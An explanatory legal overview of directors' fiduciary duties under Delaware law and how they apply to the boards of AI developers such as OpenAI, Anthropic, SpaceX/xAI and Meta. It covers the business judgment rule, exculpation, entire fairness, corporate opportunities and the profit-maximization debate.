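# Directors' fiduciary duties and the oversight of AI companies

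## What are fiduciary duties, and who owes them in an AI company?

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for another's benefit. Trustees owe one to the beneficiaries of a trust, and lawyers owe one to their clients. The directors of a company owe fiduciary duties to the company and to its stockholders, the people and institutions that own its shares. Stockholders bring most of the lawsuits against directors for breaching these duties.

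Companies build most of the leading AI systems, and each company's board of directors has legal authority over it. Directors' fiduciary duties therefore affect decisions such as how fast to develop a model, how much to spend on testing it and whether to release it. OpenAI and Anthropic have changed the usual corporate structure. Both are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit corporations whose charters name a public benefit that the directors must weigh against profit. A charitable foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of that company's board.

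### The parts of a corporation

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners. It can hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and if it fails, its stockholders ordinarily lose only what they paid for their shares. Founders create a corporation by filing a charter, formally called a certificate of incorporation, with a state. The Delaware Code requires the charter to give a registered address and the nature of the business, though a conventional company can meet the second requirement by stating in the charter that it may do anything lawful.

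*The Delaware Way*, a law journal article on the state's approach to corporate law, likens a company's charter to a constitution. The board must recommend any amendment to the charter, and the stockholders must then approve it. The article contrasts Delaware with civil law countries, where statutes tend to specify in detail how companies must operate. Delaware has few mandatory rules and lets the charter override some of them. Several of the structures at AI companies would be hard to build without that freedom.

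Stockholders supply capital, share in the company's gains and vote, mainly to elect directors and approve a few major transactions. Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs its management unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Every other state has an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials. Directors need not own stock, but they must be natural persons, so neither another company nor an AI system can hold a board seat. They usually act by majority vote at a meeting and can delegate much of their work to committees.

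Officers, such as the chief executive, run the company from day to day, and the board typically hires and fires them. An officer can also be a director, as with Dario Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive and sits on its board.

Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director at any time, with or without cause. But a charter may give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. Much of the unusual governance at AI companies depends on such provisions, which allow someone with little or no money in a company to choose its board, or a founder to keep control after selling most of the shares.

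### Why directors owe duties

People who manage other people's money may use it badly or for themselves. A chief executive might prefer higher pay or a larger company to run over a better return for investors, and investors will often not find out. Economists call this the agency problem. Stockholders cannot solve it by approving every decision themselves because, as Open Casebook's *The Basic Corporate Law Problem & Solutions* explains, the votes would take too long and many stockholders lack the expertise to judge the decisions. American corporate law relies instead on stockholder voting and on fiduciary duties, which stockholders enforce through lawsuits. These duties fill gaps in contracts, which cannot specify in advance what a manager should do in every situation.

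The best-known statement of the idea comes from *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a dispute between two business partners that *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) retells. Meinhard and Salmon had joined together to lease and develop a property in New York. As the lease neared its end, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable deal, and Salmon took it without telling Meinhard. New York's highest court held that Salmon had breached his duty to Meinhard, because the opportunity had come out of their shared enterprise. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that such partners owe each other "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", meaning a strict and exact loyalty.

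Courts gradually began to apply this language to companies. Hamermesh and Strine (2017), a law professor and Delaware's chief justice at the time, found no reported Delaware case before 1841 that used the word "fiduciary". No Delaware ruling described directors and officers as fiduciaries of the company and its owners until 1888. Within fifty years of that ruling, the state's supreme court was treating the rule as settled.

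### Care, loyalty and good faith

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a public summary that shares its title with the journal article, explains that directors need to review only the information that is material to a decision. They should read management's materials critically. Courts look at how much time the directors had, what they read, how hard they questioned it and whether they took expert advice. A director may rely in good faith on reports from officers and carefully chosen experts. This matters a good deal at an AI company, where few directors could check a technical evaluation themselves. Delaware courts find a breach only for gross negligence, which is a drastic departure from what a careful director would do.

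The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the corporation's interest ahead of their own and to act in good faith. For example, a director of an AI developer has a conflict of interest if they also own a data center business that wants the developer as a customer. A contract on terms that favor the data center business would be a typical breach. So would profiting from the developer's confidential information or taking unreasonable steps to keep a board seat.

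Good faith means honestly pursuing the corporation's interest within the law. Delaware treats it as part of loyalty, so a director can breach the duty of loyalty without profiting personally. According to the State of Delaware's summary, for example, directors may not have the company break the law for profit, even if the expected gain exceeds the fine. They must also make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for complying with the regulations that apply to it, and to monitor whether senior managers follow them.

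Directors owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Officers owe the same duties, and a stockholder who controls a company can owe duties to the other stockholders. These duties do not extend to customers, employees or the general public. A person injured by an AI system may have a claim against the company under product liability, consumer protection or contract law, but generally cannot sue the directors for breach of fiduciary duty. Directors also owe no special duty to whoever put them on the board. A director elected by one class of stock owes the same duties to the corporation and all its stockholders as every other director does.

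Nonprofit corporations have no stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that their directors instead owe care and loyalty to the purposes of the charity, and that usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. Many of the same people sit on OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit boards.

The word "fiduciary" also has looser uses. In its published charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Latsonas doubts that a duty so broad can bind anyone. Ordinary corporate law supports this doubt, since humanity holds no shares and cannot bring a stockholder's suit.

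### What directors should do and what a court will check

Because of the business judgment rule, judges do not closely review most decisions that directors make. Courts presume that a board decided on an informed basis, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. A stockholder who sues has to overcome this presumption with specific facts, and showing that the decision was unwise or turned out badly is not enough. In its summary, the State of Delaware calls the rule the centerpiece of its corporate law.

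Hamermesh and Strine give two reasons for the deference. First, risk and reward tend to go together in business, so a bad result is weak evidence of a careless decision. Second, judges are trained in law and may be poorly placed to say whether a board thought hard enough, especially when the board also had to choose how much time the question deserved. Directors who faced personal liability for honest mistakes might also avoid worthwhile risks.

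The rule protects both cautious and bold boards. Suppose one AI company's board delays a model for six more months of testing, while another's releases a similar model immediately. A court would normally leave both decisions alone, as long as each board was informed, honest and free of conflicts.

Lawyers separate the standard of conduct from the standard of review. In the definitions that Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* reproduces, the standard of conduct describes what directors are expected to do under their duties of care and loyalty. The standard of review is the test a court applies to decide whether they did it, so it determines what a plaintiff must plead and later prove.

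Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) lists Delaware's three main standards of review as the business judgment rule, enhanced scrutiny and entire fairness. Enhanced scrutiny is an intermediate test for when directors' motives are open to some doubt, such as in a sale of the company or a defense against a takeover. Entire fairness is the strict test for conflicted transactions, and it requires the defendants to show a fair process and a fair price. Many conflicted deals can avoid that test under section 144 of the Delaware statute, which bars courts from blocking them or awarding damages because of the conflict if disinterested directors knew the material facts and approved the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.

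The two standards can differ widely. If a board approves the release of a model after skimming a safety report it should have studied, it has probably fallen short of the standard of conduct. But a court would ask only whether the lapse amounted to gross negligence, and might well decide that it didn't. Even if the court found gross negligence, the directors might pay nothing, because Delaware allows a charter to include exculpation, a provision that frees directors from paying damages for breach of the duty of care. A charter cannot do the same for the duty of loyalty, so plaintiffs try hard to frame their complaints as loyalty claims.

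### Why Delaware law matters

A company's founders can incorporate it in any state, whether or not it does business there. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts then apply that state's law to disputes among the company, its directors and officers, and its stockholders. A company with investors in fifty states therefore has one set of rules for its board. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco but is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines its directors' fiduciary duties. California law still applies to much of what the company does in California, including how it treats workers and consumers.

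More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are incorporated in Delaware, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. The Division's *2023 Annual Report* attributes the state's appeal to its corporate statute, its lawyers, its filing office and the Court of Chancery, a specialist court that hears corporate cases without a jury. The court's many decisions make outcomes easier to predict, and judges in other states often consult them when their own state's law offers little guidance.

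A company can also leave Delaware if its board and stockholders agree. SpaceX moved to Texas in 2024, and worry about further departures was one reason Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21 in 2025, the law that gave section 144 its present form. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that the state had about 2.28 million registered entities at the end of 2025, some 130,000 more than a year earlier, and that its secretary of state credited the bill with helping to calm the "anxiety or unease". The count is weak evidence of the bill's effect, since it includes huge numbers of small limited liability companies and would barely change if a few dozen large corporations left. Delaware also has a financial stake in these rules, because the entities were due to bring the state more than $2.1 billion in revenue.

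### The main AI developers

Most large American AI developers are Delaware corporations, but they differ widely in who chooses the board. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, points out that others can also remove directors, although only the foundation can appoint them.

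At Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust picks four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The founders control the vote for the other three through a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes and no right to profits, according to the registration document for the company's share offering (Anthropic, *Form S-1*, 2026).

SpaceX has absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) describes Class B shares with ten votes each, whose holders elect a majority of the board. Musk holds enough stock to decide every board seat. Investors in the company's June 2026 offering therefore cannot outvote him, and fiduciary duties are one of the few protections they have. The offering was meant to raise $75 billion, Scripps News reported in *Elon Musk on brink of becoming world's first trillionaire* (2026). xAI was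 once a benefit corporation under Nevada law. It dropped that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

Meta is a Delaware corporation with two classes of voting stock. A stockholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, puts Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes at more than 61%.

The table gives the position in December 2026, except that the entries for Alphabet, Microsoft and Alibaba describe 2025.

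| Developer | Legal form | Place of incorporation | Who elects the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (OpenAI Group PBC) | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | Delaware | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders control the vote for the other three |
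| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Conventional corporation | Delaware | Stockholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes |
| Meta | Conventional corporation | Delaware | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes |
| Microsoft | Conventional corporation | Washington State | Stockholders, with one vote per share |
| SpaceX (including the former xAI) | Conventional corporation | Texas | Class B stockholders elect a majority and all stockholders elect the rest; Elon Musk controls both votes |
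| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Conventional company | Cayman Islands | Stockholders; a partnership of senior managers can nominate a majority of the directors |

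## How do courts test care, loyalty and good faith?

Delaware directors rarely have to pay money for carelessness, but they may have to for self-dealing or bad faith. The law developed this way after one board sold its company in an afternoon.

### Care and the sale of Trans Union

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the best-known case in which directors lost for carelessness alone. Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar leasing company Trans Union, arranged to sell the company to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share. He had proposed the price himself after roughly calculating what a buyer could finance with borrowed money. In September 1980 he described the deal to the board in a twenty-minute talk, and the directors approved it after about two hours. They had no written summary of the terms and no valuation of the company, and they did not ask how he had arrived at $55.

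The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves about what the company was worth. They therefore lost the protection of the business judgment rule. The directors were experienced and knew the company well, and $55 was far above the roughly $38 at which the shares had been trading, but a premium over the market price did not establish the value of the whole company. The court did not decide that the price was too low. The defendants later settled for about $23.5 million, most of which an insurer and the Pritzker family paid.

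The directors also invoked section 141(e) of the Delaware statute, which lets directors rely on officers' reports and carefully chosen experts. For outside experts, directors must also reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence. The court rejected the defense because the statute covers "good faith, not blind, reliance", and Van Gorkom had told the board almost nothing about the company's value in his talk.

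In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court listed several ways for a plaintiff to defeat this defense, such as showing that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, or that they missed an issue so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent regardless of the expert's advice. Suppose an AI company's board relies on an outside firm's finding that a new model gives attackers little help in breaking into computer networks. Section 141(e) would probably protect the board on that question. It would offer much less protection if the board treated the finding as proof that the model was also safe with respect to biological weapons, which the firm had not tested.

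### Why carelessness alone seldom leads to damages

*Van Gorkom* alarmed directors and their insurers. In 1986, within about a year, Delaware's legislature responded by enacting section 102(b)(7), which allowed companies to put exculpation clauses in their charters (*Directors Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith*, 2009). Most states soon passed similar laws, and many companies, perhaps most, amended their charters to add such a clause. Pollman (2019), in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience*, writes that directors could then "rest easy" as long as they avoided fraud, bad faith and self-dealing.

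Exculpation removes directors' liability for damages but leaves the duty of care in place. A court can still issue an injunction ordering a board to stop when it is about to act carelessly. That remedy works reasonably well for mergers, because companies announce them months before closing. It would seldom help with the release of an AI model, since stockholders usually learn about it when the public does and know little about the board's deliberations beforehand.

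A complaint filed after the harm usually fails at the first hearing if it accuses directors only of carelessness. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, but dismisses the claim because the company's charter bars damages for carelessness. This happens before the plaintiff can question witnesses or demand documents. In *In re Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court applied this rule even to conflicted deals. A plaintiff must plead disloyalty or bad faith against each independent director separately, and cannot keep a director in the case just because someone else involved in the deal had a conflict.

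The clause cannot cover disloyalty, acts "not in good faith", intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, improper personal benefits or unlawful dividends.

Section 102(b)(7) also covers officers less fully than directors. A 2022 amendment extended it to senior officers, but only for claims that stockholders bring in their own right, such as a complaint that misleading documents led them to approve a merger. The amendment does not cover derivative suits, which a stockholder brings on the corporation's behalf and in which any recovery goes to the corporation. If a reckless product release costs an AI company billions of dollars, the loss is the company's, so a suit over it would be derivative. A chief executive who was grossly negligent in preparing the release could therefore owe damages as an officer, even though the directors who approved it would owe nothing. Few such suits succeed,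 partly because the board normally controls whether the company sues its own executives.

### Conflicts and entire fairness

Courts look much harder at a decision when the people making it stand to gain personally. The leading case on entire fairness is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two people who sat on both boards used UOP's own information to work out that Signal could profitably pay up to $24 a share, and they did not tell UOP's other directors. Signal paid $21. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the deal had not met the entire fairness test, which has two parts that judges weigh together. Fair dealing concerns who started the transaction, how the parties timed and negotiated it, what they disclosed and how they obtained approval. Fair price concerns the economics of the deal.

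Entire fairness is a demanding test, and both sides often treat the choice of test as the main dispute. In January 2024 the Court of Chancery applied entire fairness to Tesla's 2018 pay package for Elon Musk, worth about $56 billion, and canceled it. Musk held only about 22% of the shares, but the judge found that he had controlled the transaction through his influence over the company and its directors. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the package. As Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* explains, the justices ruled only that cancellation was the wrong remedy. They left open whether Musk had been a controlling stockholder and whether he or the directors had breached any duty.

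### The 2025 amendments and *Rutledge*

By then the legislature had changed the rules for future cases. To escape entire fairness, Delaware courts had required a controlling stockholder to get approval from both a committee of independent directors and a vote of the other stockholders. Senate Bill 21, which the governor signed in March 2025, amended section 144 so that either approval is enough. Deals that take a company private still need both, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. The committee must have at least two members. Defendants who get neither approval can still win by proving that the deal was fair.

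The bill also narrowed the definition of a controlling stockholder. To qualify, someone who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the board now needs at least one-third of the voting power plus managerial authority that together amount to majority control. Musk's stake in the pay case would have been too small to meet this definition.

A dispute at Clearway Energy tested whether the legislature could do this. Clearway bought assets from its majority stockholder in April 2024 with the approval of a committee of directors but without a stockholder vote (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025). The defendants would have faced entire fairness review under the old rules, but the committee's approval could end the case under the new ones. The plaintiff argued that the amendments violated the state constitution by taking away the Court of Chancery's power to do equity, that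 is, to judge fairness and order remedies beyond damages. He or she also objected that the amendments wiped out claims over deals made before the bill passed.

The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* on February 27, 2026 (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). It reasoned that the legislature had changed the law the Court of Chancery applies but not that court's jurisdiction. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to send deals with controlling stockholders to an informed, disinterested committee, the disinterested minority stockholders, or both.

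At some companies, such as Meta, one person controls the stockholder vote. If Meta bought an AI startup that Mark Zuckerberg owned, two disinterested directors could now shield the purchase from a fairness trial under section 144, provided they did their work properly. If their committee was grossly negligent, the deal would lose that protection and Zuckerberg would again have to defend it as fair, though the committee members themselves might owe no damages.

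Litigation over founders' power has continued since the amendments. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reported that in November 2026 the court let Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, seek immediate review of an injunction against a stock restructuring designed to preserve its founders' control. The court also set a January hearing in a similar dispute over Meta's plan to create nonvoting shares. In a CLS Blue Sky Blog post that month, the law professor Jonathan Macey accused the court of judicial activism over the Cloudflare opinions.

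### Corporate opportunities and the founding of xAI

Directors and officers can also be disloyal by taking for themselves a business that should have gone to the company. In the 1930s Charles Guth ran Loft, which made candy and sold soft drinks in its stores. He acquired the Pepsi-Cola brand after its owner went bankrupt, kept it for himself and his family's company, and built it up with Loft's money, staff and facilities. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939) the Delaware Supreme Court made him hand the Pepsi shares to Loft.

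Under the test from that case, a director or officer may not take an opportunity if the company could afford it, it falls within the company's line of business, the company has an interest or reasonable expectation in it, and taking it would put the person's own interest in conflict with the company's. In *Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* (1996), the court said judges should weigh these factors together. Robert Broz sat on a mobile phone company's board and bought a Michigan license for his own business. He won because the phone company had recently emerged from bankruptcy, was selling its licenses and did not want another. Broz had asked some of his fellow directors informally but had never put the purchase to the board. The court held that a director does not have to offer the opportunity to the company formally, though doing so gives the director much better protection against a legal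 challenge.

Tesla stockholders invoked this doctrine over xAI, an AI company that Musk founded in 2023 while he was Tesla's chief executive. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) describes two suits filed in June 2024. Rhode Island's public employee pension system alleged that Musk had usurped a corporate opportunity by founding xAI and had hired away Tesla's staff. A pension fund for bakers and truck drivers in Cleveland, suing with two other investors, added that Musk had diverted microchips from Tesla to xAI and the social network X, and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's products. Both suits also accused the other directors of failing to oversee Musk. The Cleveland fund and its co-plaintiffs called it "preposterous" that a chief executive could do this with the board's evident approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Is Taking Value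 From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024).

The plaintiffs had a serious case under the *Guth* factors. Tesla had more than $20 billion in cash in 2023. It was already developing self-driving software and humanoid robots, and Musk had long described it as an AI company. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* reported that the plaintiffs also claimed Musk started xAI after failing to engineer a merger between Tesla and OpenAI. If true, this would suggest that Tesla had a place in his plans for general AI. Musk could answer that chatbots are a different business from cars, and that the board knew about xAI and did not object. But the board's consent would count only if the directors were independent enough. The claims about chips, staff and data are simpler because they concern things Tesla already had.

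No court has ruled on the merits of these claims. Tesla's stockholders voted to move the company to Texas on June 13, 2024, the day the Cleveland group sued, and they approved a bylaw that sends derivative suits to Texas courts. On April 13, 2026, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David enforced the bylaw and dismissed the cases. She declined to weigh the plaintiffs' objection that Texas law is less favorable to stockholders, because the stockholders had chosen the forum. On May 13, the investors asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026), and the appeal appears to be pending.

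If the plaintiffs won on the merits, a court could in principle treat Musk's interest in xAI as Tesla's property, as the *Guth* court did with Pepsi. That would be much harder now that SpaceX has absorbed xAI and sold shares to the public, so damages are the more likely remedy.

### Disney and the meaning of bad faith

After 1986, good faith became the main route around exculpation for plaintiffs who could not find a conflict of interest. The Disney litigation showed how narrow that route is. In 1995 Disney hired Michael Ovitz, a Hollywood agent, as its president. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that the board approved his pay after looking at a term sheet instead of the full contract, in a meeting of about an hour that covered several other subjects. It adds that Disney dismissed him fourteen months later with severance worth about $130 million.

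The process resembled the one in *Van Gorkom*, but the directors won after a long trial, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2006. It agreed that the board had fallen well short of best practice. But the compensation committee's members had known roughly what an early exit would cost, and the court did not consider their conduct grossly negligent.

The court also explained how bad faith differs from carelessness. Acting with actual intent to harm the company is bad faith, but gross negligence without that intent is not. The court held that consciously disregarding a known duty, which falls between the two, is also bad faith. In the opinion, which Open Casebook reproduces, the justices found support in section 102(b)(7), which lists acts "not in good faith" separately from intentional misconduct and knowing violations of law. They reasoned that the legislature must have had some further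 kind of wrongdoing in mind.

The opinion gives three examples of bad faith. A director might intentionally act for a purpose other than the company's best interests, act with the intent to break the law, or intentionally fail to act in the face of a known duty. All three depend on the director's state of mind. A board that never thinks to ask for a model's safety tests has been careless, but directors who know they ought to see the tests and choose not to have acted in bad faith, and exculpation will not protect them.

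For some years it was unclear whether good faith was a separate duty. In *Delaware's Good Faith*, Sale grouped *Van Gorkom* with the early case on directors' oversight under "non-loyalty" duties. The Delaware Supreme Court settled the question in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), holding that good faith is part of the duty of loyalty. Stockholders of AmSouth, a bank, had sued its directors after the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit.

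In *The New Concept of Loyalty in Corporate Law*, Gold points out that directors can now be disloyal even while trying to benefit the company. Gold defends the change as consistent with an ordinary idea of loyalty, being true to someone. The change had less effect on damages than on theory, because section 102(b)(7) already expressly excluded bad faith from exculpation.

*A Theory of Corporate Bad Faith*, published by the law professor Robert Rhee on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2026, offers a more recent classification. It identifies four forms of bad faith, each a distinct theory that a plaintiff can pursue: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of law, violation of the duty of oversight, and corporate waste. Oversight claims accuse directors of consciously failing to monitor the company or respond to warnings. Waste means a deal so one-sided that no sensible businessperson could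 think the company got fair value, such as paying a large fee for nothing. Danger to the public is not one of the four forms, so lawfully releasing a hazardous model to earn money for the company is not bad faith on the ground of that danger alone.

### One release, four boards

Suppose a conventional Delaware company with a standard exculpation clause has built an AI model that, according to the company's own tests, can break into hospital computer systems. The board approves the model's release. Criminals use the model against several hospitals, and the company pays heavy settlements and loses customers. A stockholder brings a derivative suit against the directors.

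| What the board did | Test | Likely outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Informed and disinterested.** The directors studied the results, questioned the safety team and judged that the safeguards were good enough. | Business judgment rule | The court dismisses the suit, even though the decision turned out badly. |
| **Uninformed.** The directors approved the release in ten minutes and never asked about testing. | Gross negligence | The directors may have breached the duty of care, but the charter bars damages and the court dismisses the suit. |
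| **Conflicted.** Most of the directors own a cloud company that will earn large fees from the release. | Entire fairness, unless disinterested directors or stockholders gave approval that satisfies section 144 | Without that approval, the directors must prove that the arrangement was fair to the company or face damages. With it, they probably win. |
| **Knowingly unlawful.** The company's lawyers warned that a statute required outside testing first, and the directors went ahead to beat a competitor. | Bad faith, as a breach of loyalty | The directors are liable for the company's resulting losses, and exculpation does not apply. |

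The conflict in the third case must be one that other stockholders do not share. Directors of AI companies often hold a lot of stock, and a fast release may make them much richer. Courts generally see such holdings as aligning directors with the other stockholders, so the holdings would not trigger entire fairness review by themselves. An investor worried that a board is rushing a release because of its own wealth has no loyalty claim unless the directors gain something that other stockholders do not.

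The knowingly unlawful release is the easiest to condemn but can still be hard to prove. The plaintiff needs evidence of what the directors knew, usually from minutes, emails or legal memos, but Delaware limits stockholders' access to company records. The plaintiff must also show that the violation caused a loss. If the skipped test would have found nothing new, the directors could argue that the company would have had to pay the settlements anyway, and that they owe at most the fine for skipping the test.

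Even strong claims of this kind can fail if the company is sold. An explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, and stockholders accused the directors of letting the company flout safety rules for profit. A Delaware judge wrote in 2011 that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" and thought the claims strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. But another company was buying Massey, and the sale ended the stockholders' right to sue on Massey's behalf. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claims in 2017 without a trial.

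## Must directors of an ordinary company put profit ahead of public safety?

Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation must try to increase its value over the long term for the benefit of its stockholders. They may spend money or forgo revenue to protect the public if they believe this will also help the company, and courts rarely question that belief. They may not knowingly sacrifice the company's value for the public's sake alone. They also may not have the company break the law, even if doing so would be profitable.

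### Where the rule comes from

In 1916 Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends to the stockholders of the extremely profitable Ford Motor Company. He wanted to expand production and cut car prices, and said he hoped to spread the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company and had started a rival one, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ordered Ford to pay a dividend of about $19 million. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Delaware ruling about Meta, Laster (2024) quotes the Michigan court's view that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". In that court's view, directors could decide how to pursue profit but could not replace it with another goal. The judges still allowed most of Ford's expansion because they did not consider themselves business experts.

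Delaware courts apply much the same rule. One of the clearest statements of it is in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (2013), which held that directors must maximize the corporation's value over the long term for those who supply its equity capital. They may consider other groups "only instrumentally", meaning as a way of helping stockholders. The case concerned the 2005 sale of Trados, a software company backed by venture capital firms, for $60 million. Managers and other employees received $7.8 million, and the rest went to the holders of preferred stock, mainly the venture firms, who had a contractual right to collect first. The common stockholders got nothing, but the directors won because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale.

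A Delaware corporation has no end date by default, so a loss that a dangerous product might cause it in ten years counts against this year's profit.

The rule is strictest when a board sells the company for cash. In 1985 the investor Ronald Perelman tried to take over the cosmetics maker Revlon. To resist him, Revlon's board bought back some of the company's shares in exchange for notes, a form of debt. The notes later fell in price, and the board accepted a rival bid partly because that bidder promised to support their price. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1986 that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Once they had decided to sell, they had become "auctioneers" whose job was to get stockholders the best price.

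Directors may look after a company's lenders, staff and neighbors because a company that stays in business can gain from treating them well. Stockholders who have been bought out for cash gain nothing from that goodwill. The board of a conventional AI developer therefore could not accept the lower of two firm cash offers just because that buyer had a better safety record. This rule, known as the Revlon duty, does not apply to public benefit corporations. The board would have more freedom to consider safety if stockholders received shares in a buyer that no single investor controlled, since they would still bear losses from any later disaster.

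Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who controlled craigslist, tested how far a continuing business could put its mission first. They let people post most classified advertisements on the site for free. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004, and Newmark and Buckmaster held the rest. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) writes that eBay launched a competing American site in June 2007. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with several measures, including a poison pill that would have severely diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares. They defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's culture of public service.

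The court canceled the pill and a related issue of new stock but upheld a change to board elections that stopped eBay from choosing a director on its own, as Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* explains. Voss (2010), in *The eBay Decision*, describes the case as Delaware's first on whether protecting a corporate culture can justify a poison pill when the aim is unrelated to stockholder value. Chancellor William Chandler decided that it could not. He wrote that "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least" that directors who choose a for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders.

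Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they had used the company's legal powers against a fellow stockholder, which led the court to apply enhanced scrutiny, and because they had openly denied trying to increase stockholder value. The ruling did not require craigslist to charge more or sell more advertising.

### How much room a cautious board has

Most safety decisions involve no sale of the company, takeover defense or conflict of interest, so the business judgment rule applies. A board then needs only a reason that a rational person could connect to the company's long-term value.

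*Nemec v. Shrader* (2010) shows how wide that range is. Shortly before selling a business unit, a company bought back retired executives' shares for about $162 each. The retirees would have received roughly $700 a share from the sale. The buyback gave the remaining stockholders an extra $60 million, and the Delaware Supreme Court found no breach of duty. Laster adds that the directors could have let the retirees keep their shares if they believed that treating former staff well would make current staff work harder and stay longer. The business judgment rule would have protected either choice.

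An AI company's board has stronger reasons than these for delaying a dangerous model. A disaster could bankrupt the company, drive away customers or lead to much stricter regulation, and researchers who think the company reckless may leave for a competitor. Any one of these risks would normally justify the delay, even if it costs billions of dollars and many stockholders object. Directors do not have to follow the wishes of investors who want a quick profit.

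But the business judgment rule equally protects a board that releases the model immediately, so the law protects directors who choose caution but does not require them to do so.

The directors also need to believe the reason they give. A board breaches its duty if it thinks a delay will hurt the company and invents a business case to hide its real motive, even if nobody finds out. In practice, evidence of the breach would have to come from internal records or from statements like those of Newmark and Buckmaster.

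### Is profit maximization really a binding rule?

Scholars have argued about this since the 1930s. The law professor Adolf Berle wrote in 1931 that managers must use all their powers for the benefit of stockholders. Merrick Dodd replied the next year that business had a social function as well as a profit-making one. In 1954 Berle conceded that Dodd had won. Laster reads both men as agreeing that the law favored stockholders. On this reading, Dodd argued for a change, and Berle conceded only that executives had come to see their companies as citizens with civic duties.

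Some modern critics deny that the rule exists in any useful sense. Lynn Stout argued in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008) that the Michigan court did not need its famous statement to decide the case, which was really about how a controlling stockholder had treated the minority. She also pointed out that the business judgment rule lets directors sacrifice profit as long as they do not admit to it. It is reasonable to doubt that directors have a duty to put profit first if courts will almost never enforce it.

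Leo Strine took the opposite view in *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), written while he was Delaware's chief justice. He wrote that directors had to make stockholder welfare "their sole end", and he accused advocates of corporate social responsibility of pretending otherwise. He argued that people who wanted companies to do less harm should press for regulation. Since retiring, he has become more sympathetic to reforming corporate law itself and has called for wider use of public benefit corporations, but Laster notes that Strine still describes current Delaware law the same way.

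The craigslist ruling supports Strine's view, because the directors' refusal to pursue stockholder value helped decide the case. *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017), an article in a business ethics journal, reports that many commentators read the ruling as decisive, but concludes that a duty to pursue stockholder value may still leave room for a commitment to social responsibility.

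Much of the dispute comes from the gap between the standard of conduct and the standard of review. Strine correctly describes what Delaware judges tell directors to aim for, but Stout is right that judges seldom check whether directors do so. The rule therefore has the most influence on directors who take legal advice seriously or must explain in writing why they turned down a profitable course.

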